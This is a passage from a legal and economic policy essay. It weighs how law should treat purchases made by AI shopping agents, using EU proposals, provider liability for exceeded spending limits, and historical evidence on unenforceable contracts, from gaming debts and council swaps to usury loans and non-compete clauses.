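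Another example is a rule that a free trial would become a paid subscription only if the consumer expressly confirmed it at the end. This would help people whose assistants sign them up for trials. Busch objects that a seller could avoid the rule by charging €1 for the trial. The rule would also do little good if the assistant could give the confirmation.

The proposal deals with fairness in contracts only "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C commercial practices" (B2C means business to consumer). National contract law would probably still determine whether the traveller owes the hotel €480. The first of Busch's three priorities in July was to clarify when contracts made through agents are valid.

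None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions. The regulation would apply 12 months after it enters into force, but under the timetable some of it may not become binding until 2030.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the proposal for repeatedly relying on off switches. Companies would mostly have to let users turn off features such as endless scrolling, and she expects this to work as badly as cookie banners, with confusing settings that people learn to click past. She leaves the rules on AI agents for separate analysis, but approval requests from agents carry the same risk. If an assistant asks its user to approve every €3 purchase, the user will soon approve a €780 one without reading it.

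Guidance from regulators is less advanced than the legislation. The Commission's guidance on unfair commercial practices dates from 2021, before people had shopping agents, and the American commentary on Regulation E uses relatives and colleagues as its examples. Theresa Schopper, a minister in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, has called for EU rules to protect consumers whose agents misunderstand a task, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Regeln für KI im Online-Handel* (2026).

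### What easy exit would cost

Lawmakers could extend the 14-day right to cancel to everything an AI agent buys. The objection is that sellers would pass on the cost. Suppose a hotel sells 100 rooms at €100, customers cancel ten, and the hotel resells five. It would have to charge about 5% more to earn the same revenue, and people who book carefully by hand would pay the increase too. Sellers that can recognise agents might instead refuse to serve them, as Amazon tried to do with Perplexity's.

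Supporters reply that sellers already include the cost of returns in their prices. European online shops have had to let customers cancel within 14 days since 2014, and many hotels sell the same room at a refundable and a non-refundable rate, so customers can see what the right to cancel costs. This answers the objection fairly well for goods such as jackets and kettles, but not for hotel rooms, which the law already exempts from the 14-day right for the reason the objectors give. Extending the right to hotel rooms would also take away the cheaper non-refundable rate from travellers who deliberately choose it.

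The nuisance of returning things also holds down current return rates. An assistant that can cancel as easily as it can buy could watch prices for 14 days and reorder whenever they fell. Postage limits this for goods, but little would limit it for a broadband contract.

It would be better to keep the airline and hotel contracts enforceable and make the assistant's provider pay when the assistant breaks a clear limit. The provider can use ordinary code to check the total against the limit before the assistant pays, which neither the traveller nor the hotel can do. If she takes the trip, she should recover the €180 above her limit. If she can't go, she has a claim to the whole €780, less anything she could get back by cancelling. If one booking in a thousand went €180 over the limit, the provider's cost would average 18 cents a booking, which it could recover in its price.

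This rule would not cover a request for a trip costing "around €600", where it's unclear that the assistant did anything wrong. It also would not help someone who runs a free open-source assistant with no company behind it. That user's only real protection is the screen that asks for approval.

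## Whether withholding enforcement changes behaviour

Refusing to enforce certain contracts matters only to people who expect to need a court, and no state has tried it with contracts formed by AI agents. But courts have refused to enforce several other kinds of deal, sometimes for more than a century, and some of the people affected changed their behaviour, while others did not.

### The supplier's odds

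Suppose the valve supplier knows that no court will help it against a customer with an unregistered agent. If the manufacturer takes the 10,000 valves, the supplier makes $10,000. If the market price falls to $8 and the manufacturer refuses delivery, the supplier loses $20,000. With a chance *p* of refusal, its average result from filling the order on credit is:

(1 − *p*) × $10,000 − *p* × $20,000

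The supplier's expected profit is positive only if *p*, the chance that the buyer refuses the order, is below one third. At a 10% chance of refusal the order is still worth $7,000 on average, so a supplier that trusts its customer will go ahead even if no court would enforce the contract. The policy mainly deters suppliers dealing with strangers. It also worries suppliers with many similar customers, because buyers tend to refuse when the price has dropped, and a drop affects all of a supplier's orders at once.

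A deposit changes the odds, provided the supplier can keep it:

| Deposit | Supplier's loss if the manufacturer refuses | Filling the order pays if the chance of refusal is below |
|---|---|---|
| none | $20,000 | 33% |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | 40% |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $20,000 | nothing | 100% |

A $20,000 deposit removes the supplier's risk, but it doesn't make the manufacturer take the valves. The manufacturer would lose $30,000 by paying $110,000 for valves worth $80,000, so it still saves $10,000 by forfeiting the deposit. If a court orders the deposit returned, the supplier is back in the position shown in the first row, having already bought the valves.

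The right to sue is also worth less than the damages, because American litigants usually pay their own lawyers. If a lawsuit costs $15,000, a supplier that loses the right to bring a $30,000 claim is $15,000 worse off. The average agent order on Forter's network was $218, which is too little to sue over, so withholding enforcement has little direct effect on everyday shopping.

### Bets that courts would not enforce

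The best historical case for the policy comes from speculation in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat. In *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (2009), the law professor Lynn Stout describes an old common-law rule against "difference contracts", which the US Supreme Court set out in *Irwin v. Williar* in 1884. Two people could legally bet on the price of wheat, but a court would make the loser pay only if at least one of them owned the wheat or had a legal duty to take it, and so was using the bet to reduce an existing risk. Courts still apply a similar test to insurance, and won't enforce a fire policy on a stranger's house.

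Speculators responded by setting up private exchanges such as the Chicago Mercantile, with rules on who could join and how members offset gains against losses. Members also had to put up margin, a deposit that a trader tops up when prices move the wrong way. This solves the supplier's deposit problem for thousands of traders at once. If the valves had traded on such an exchange, the manufacturer would have had to add cash as the price slid from $10 to $8, so by morning it would have owed little that it could refuse to pay.

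Britain made all financial derivatives enforceable in 1986, and Congress did the same in 2000, after American regulators had exempted several kinds during the 1990s. By 2008 the assets underlying the world's derivatives had a face value of about $600 trillion. Stout argues that refusing to enforce speculative derivatives had kept off-exchange speculation in check at no cost to the taxpayer, and that judges had little trouble telling hedges from bets. In a later summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2011), she attributes the 2008 financial crisis mainly to the act of 2000.

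Her figures are weaker evidence than they look. Face value is the size of the thing people bet on, which is far larger than the money they stand to lose. She also compares the $67 trillion covered by credit default swaps (bets on whether a borrower will repay its bonds) with the $15 trillion of bonds issued by American companies, and infers that speculation dominated. But the $67 trillion is a worldwide figure, and it counts dealers' offsetting contracts separately.

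In a comment printed with the article, the economist Jean Helwege objects that banks such as Washington Mutual and Lehman failed because of mortgages, which the old rule didn't cover. She adds that those banks would still have collapsed if the insurer AIG had never sold credit default swaps. This is a good objection to Stout's account of the crisis, but it weakens much less the narrower claim that supports conditions on AI-made contracts, which is that traders moved to exchanges because courts wouldn't enforce their contracts elsewhere.

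If AI agents' users reacted the same way, they would build marketplaces with deposits and membership rules, and most would never need a court. Whether that counts as success depends on the aim of withholding enforcement. The exchanges made speculation safer for traders, but they had no reason to check anything that only outsiders cared about. A marketplace for AI agents would have reason to check that each agent's user could pay, but might have none to check that an official could trace the agent.

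### A century and a half of betting on credit

British gambling law gives a longer record. Section 18 of the Gaming Act 1845 made gaming contracts void, so bookmakers couldn't sue customers who lost on credit, and customers couldn't sue for their winnings. Horse racing and betting continued anyway. According to the British Horseracing Authority's *Tattersalls Committee Removed from the Rules of Racing*, a private committee settled disputes between bettors and bookmakers and set the rules for betting at racecourses. Anyone who ignored its rulings risked exclusion from the courses, and an excluded bookmaker lost his living.

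The rule on debts didn't stop people betting, but the history can't show how much it reduced betting, because Parliament was also using criminal law and banned cash betting shops from 1853 until the early 1960s. Section 18 posed no risk to a bookmaker who took cash at the racecourse, because he already held the customer's money when the race began.

Parliament abandoned the approach in the Gambling Act 2005. Part 17 repealed section 18 of the Gaming Act 1845, and under section 335 the fact that a contract relates to gambling no longer prevents its enforcement. The change took effect on 1 September 2007 and didn't make earlier bets enforceable. The racing authority later dropped the Tattersalls Committee from its rules. The committee continued under another body because racecourse bookmakers' licences now require an independent service for disputes.

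Britain had replaced its refusal to enforce gambling contracts with conditions on gambling businesses. Lee Gibson, who had a gambling disorder, sued the betting exchange Betfair for his losses. He argued, among other things, that all his bets were void if Betfair had breached its licence conditions (*Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)*). The Court of Appeal rejected this argument when it dismissed his appeal in 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *Gibson v Betfair*. A legislature that wants an unmet condition to void an AI agent's contract should therefore say so expressly, because a court may not infer it from a licensing scheme.

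The trial judge also found that if Betfair had stopped Gibson from gambling, he would have gambled just as much elsewhere. Firms might similarly go elsewhere. If one valve supplier refuses to deal with a manufacturer's unregistered agent, the manufacturer can try the next, and it can keep buying as long as a few careless suppliers remain.

### When the loser finds the loophole

Speculators and bookmakers knew the rule and planned around it. British banks that dealt with local councils in the 1980s did not know their contracts would turn out to be void, and their experience shows the risk of making such contracts unknowingly.

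In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange payments on an agreed sum, one at a fixed interest rate and the other at a rate that moves with the market. Parliament limited what councils could borrow, as the Lords explained in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others*. Some swaps began with a large payment to the council, which worked like a loan but escaped the limits. Lord Goff said in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996) that people at the time saw no risk in these deals, because councils were financially secure and everyone assumed they had the power to make them.

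On 24 January 1991 the House of Lords held in *Hazell* that councils had no power to enter into swaps. A judgment in the *Westdeutsche* case described the swaps as void but not illegal. Councils facing years of losses on their swaps no longer owed the payments. Lord Goff recorded the "grave concern" of banks, especially foreign ones, that had dealt in good faith.

Courts then had to unwind the payments. Westdeutsche, a German bank, had paid Islington council £2.5 million in June 1987 and received less than £1.4 million back. It recovered the balance of about £1.15 million, but only with simple interest. Another bank's swap with a different council had run its full five years by September 1987, leaving the council £384,409 ahead. Both sides had done everything they promised, yet the Court of Appeal let the bank reclaim the money in a 1998 judgment, available on the free case archive BAILII.

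That is a bad precedent for the supplier's deposit, because a court that treated the valve contract as void might reopen the payments long after all the valves had arrived.

*Hazell* did eventually change behaviour, though perhaps too much. The ruling applied to deals banks had already made, so they could not adapt in advance, but afterwards they avoided many swaps that would probably have been lawful. Local Government Lawyer describes sound legal arguments that councils can now make swaps, but says bankers still think of the 1991 ruling whenever someone proposes one. A register that a supplier can check in a second would cause less of this caution than a vague test of whether an agent was "adequately supervised".

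California's rule on unlicensed builders is well known and much harsher. Under section 7031 of the state's Business and Professions Code, an unlicensed contractor can't sue for payment at all, according to Levelset, a company that helps builders get paid. Customers can also recover everything they have already paid if they sue within a year. The law firm Bay Legal notes that the rule applies even if the work was good and the customer knew the builder had no licence. In 1991 the state's Supreme Court rejected a claim by an unlicensed firm that had built a wave pool, even though the firm said the owner had never meant to keep its promise to pay.

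Such a rule rewards customers who wait for the work to finish and then look for a defect in the paperwork. Porter Simon's *The Potential Cost of Contracting in California Without a License* describes a dispute over a contract that named an unlicensed company, Panterra Development. A related company, Panterra GP, said it was the real contractor and asked for the final payment. The owners refused and demanded the return of $7 million. Tyson & Mendes' *Contractors Claiming Workers Compensation Exemption Can Lose Much More* reports that homeowners' lawyers increasingly add repayment claims to lawsuits over building defects. The penalty also applies to firms whose licences lapsed by accident, according to Mondaq's *Landmark Contractor Licensing Case Limits Disgorgement Remedy in California*, and it takes no account of what the contractor has already paid subcontractors.

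A rule like California's would unreasonably let the manufacturer accept and use all 10,000 valves, then reclaim its $110,000 on discovering that the supplier's selling agent had never joined the register.

Unlicensed builders still work despite the penalty. In 2015 the City of San Diego warned homeowners that some of these builders have the owner take out the permit, which implies that the owner is doing the work personally. The rule has probably persuaded many builders to get a licence, since a firm with $7 million at stake is bound to notice it. But unlicensed contracting is also a crime in California, so it is impossible to say how much of the effect comes from the courts' refusal to order payment.

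### Lenders who noticed and borrowers who didn't

The clearest measurements come from consumer loans. Usury laws cap the interest a lender may charge, and in New York and Connecticut a loan above the cap is void, so the borrower needn't repay even the sum borrowed. National banks were exempt, and most people assumed that a loan kept the exemption after the bank sold it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that it didn't.

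*How Does Legal Enforceability Affect Consumer Lending* (Honigsberg, Jackson and Squire, 2017) compared almost 950,000 loans issued in 2015 from three online lending platforms. The platforms took about two months to react to the ruling. After the ruling, the number of new loans at more than 16% interest, New York's cap, rose 65% in New York and Connecticut and 125% in states outside the court's territory. Loans at 16% or less, which the ruling didn't affect, grew by almost the same amount in both places (97% and 95%).

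Borrowers with poor credit found it harder to get loans. In the two states, the number of loans to people with the lowest credit scores fell by about half, while elsewhere it more than doubled. In the first half of the year, the platforms made hundreds of loans in the two states to people with scores below 640, but they made none after July.

Honigsberg and colleagues found no sign that borrowers stopped paying because of the ruling, although many could now argue that they owed nothing. Some had probably never heard of it. Others may have feared a lawsuit or a worse credit score, or thought it wrong not to repay. The ruling's future was also uncertain, and the data cover only its first seven months. Investors seem to have expected borrowers to keep paying, since they cut the price of affected loans noticeably only when the borrower was already behind on payments.

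The ruling had a strong effect because these loans ran for three and a half years on average. A lender hands over the whole sum on the first day and then depends on the borrower to repay it over years. A supplier shipping valves on 60 days' credit faces a milder version of the same risk, and a shop that takes payment before it ships doesn't face it at all. If legislators stopped courts from enforcing contracts made by unregistered agents, the first effect would probably be that suppliers with lawyers withdrew credit from small customers who hadn't got round to registering, and those customers might not know why.

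### Clauses that people obey anyway

Good evidence supports Wilf-Townsend's worry that people obey terms no court would enforce. Non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining a competitor, are the best-studied example, because some American states, most famously California, refuse to enforce them. Employers in those states use them anyway. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (2020), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, estimates that about 18% of American workers have one and that only 10% negotiate over it.

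Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, surveyed 11,500 workers and found that those with noncompete clauses changed jobs less often, whether or not their state enforces the clauses. When they did move, they more often went to a firm that didn't compete with their employer. In an earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), workers said the clause was a factor in about 40% of the offers they turned down from competitors. Whether their state's courts would enforce the clause explained almost none of these decisions, but a reminder from the employer raised the likelihood of refusing an offer by 39 percentage points.

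A survey can't rule out that employers give non-competes to people who were likely to stay anyway. To avoid that problem, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, ran an experiment with two competing finance firms, one of which made about 14,000 offers of short freelance jobs to recruiters. The contracts were randomly assigned to have no non-compete, one on page seven, or one that the firm pointed out prominently. The researchers required that nobody ever enforce the clauses.

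In an experiment with freelance workers, some contracts prominently displayed a clause against working for a competitor, while others hid it on page seven. Half of those who opened a contract with the hidden clause spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. At first, neither version had a detectable effect on who went to work for the competitor. After the first firm sent departing workers a message reminding them of their obligations, those with the prominent clause were 36% less likely to move than workers without one, and those with the hidden clause were 52% less likely. The effect also appeared in states where no court would have enforced the clause, which is strong evidence that a polite reminder can change behaviour even when a clause is unenforceable. The jobs were brief, so the percentages may not carry over to permanent staff.

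Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, reports that about 70% of employees in states that don't enforce non-compete clauses wrongly believe that their courts would. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that explaining the law to workers changed their beliefs, but the clause still affected them.

A merchant could send the same sort of message to a shopper whose unregistered agent had ordered an online course. "Your payment is overdue" would be enough to make most people pay, and it costs nothing to send automatically. To protect her, a legislature would have to extend Wilf-Townsend's penalty for unenforceable terms to payment demands like this one. An AI agent that handled the shopper's bills might check the law for her, or it might pay, as some agents in Chen and colleagues' test did when sellers charged them twice.

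### Ways of collecting without a court

Stout's speculators needed decades to build their exchanges. The users of AI agents already have several ways to get paid without a judge.

The simplest way for a shop to avoid relying on the courts is to take payment instantly. A shop that charges the card before it ships never needs to sue the customer for payment, whatever is recorded in the register about the customer's agent. A customer who regrets the purchase does need the court's help, and if the court declines to act, the shop keeps the money.

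Platforms can punish a customer who backs out. Suppose the manufacturer saves $2,000 a month by buying through an online marketplace that bans anyone who refuses a confirmed order. Refusing the valves would save it $30,000 once, but the ban would cost it that much in 15 months. A firm that expected to use the marketplace for longer than that would take the valves. The Tattersalls Committee could punish bookmakers in the same way.

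Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle disputes, goes further because courts enforce it. After the 2015 usury ruling, a customer brought a class action against the platform LendingClub, and in January 2017 the judge sent the case to arbitration, as Honigsberg and colleagues note. The US Supreme Court had held in 2006, in another case about an allegedly usurious loan, that when a contract contains an arbitration clause, the arbitrator normally decides whether the contract as a whole is illegal. An arbitrator ought to apply a state's rule on unregistered agents. But if the arbitrator ignored it and awarded the supplier $30,000, a court could overturn the award only on narrow grounds, which don't include ordinary legal error.

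The result might differ if, under the law, no contract had ever formed, because a court usually decides whether the parties agreed to anything, including arbitration. Toomey's view would therefore be harder to avoid through arbitration than a rule that only makes a contract unenforceable.

Self-executing code needs neither a judge nor an arbitrator. Cole (2019) argues in *The Long Convergence* that smart contracts let the parties tailor contract law to their own deal. Suppose the manufacturer's agent locks $110,000 in a smart contract that pays the supplier when the carrier records delivery. The staff discover the mistake at eight in the morning but can't stop the payment. When the valves arrive, the program pays and the manufacturer loses $30,000, the same amount it would owe if courts held users to everything their agents did.

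When a court refuses to enforce a contract, it usually protects whoever hasn't paid yet. Here the code has already made the payment, so the refusal protects the recipient, and the manufacturer would have to sue to get anything back.

### Conditions on the substitutes

Legislators could attach the conditions to these private methods instead. Card networks are the easiest target, because there are few of them and they already reverse payments. A statute could give cardholders a right to reverse a purchase if an unregistered agent made it and the seller could have checked. Sellers would quickly start checking, since they would lose the money automatically and couldn't count on the customer's ignorance. But dishonest customers would leave their agents unregistered on purpose, so the right would have to exclude anyone who had kept and used the goods.

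The law could require marketplaces to check the register before they let an agent trade, and to offer an independent dispute service, as British bookmakers must. That would probably work for large marketplaces with offices and bank accounts, but it would do little about thousands of small shops that take orders through ordinary web pages.

Arbitration is harder for an American state to regulate. The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that single out arbitration, so a state would have to apply its condition to every contract that agents make and trust arbitrators to follow it. Congress could let courts review arbitration awards on this point. Without such review, firms would adjust their terms to whatever the courts allowed. The Cato Institute's *Consumer Protection Without Law* observes that when courts strike down an arbitration clause, businesses change it just enough to make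 it legally acceptable.

For self-executing code, the only effective condition is an order to pay money back. A judge can't halt a program that nobody controls, but can order the supplier, an identifiable company with assets, to return part of what the program paid it. For the valves, the fairest amount would be $10,000, the supplier's profit, which would leave the supplier no worse off than before the sale. The manufacturer would keep the valves and bear the $20,000 fall in their value. If the seller were anonymous and abroad, and the goods were data or digital tokens, a repayment order would be worthless.

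Each of these measures is less simple than non-enforcement. A regulator who supervises card networks and marketplaces has to hire staff, carry out inspections and decide which businesses to cover, and a court that orders repayment has to calculate who lost what. Supervision is still much less work than licensing every agent, since a few dozen payment companies and marketplaces probably handle most of agents' purchases.
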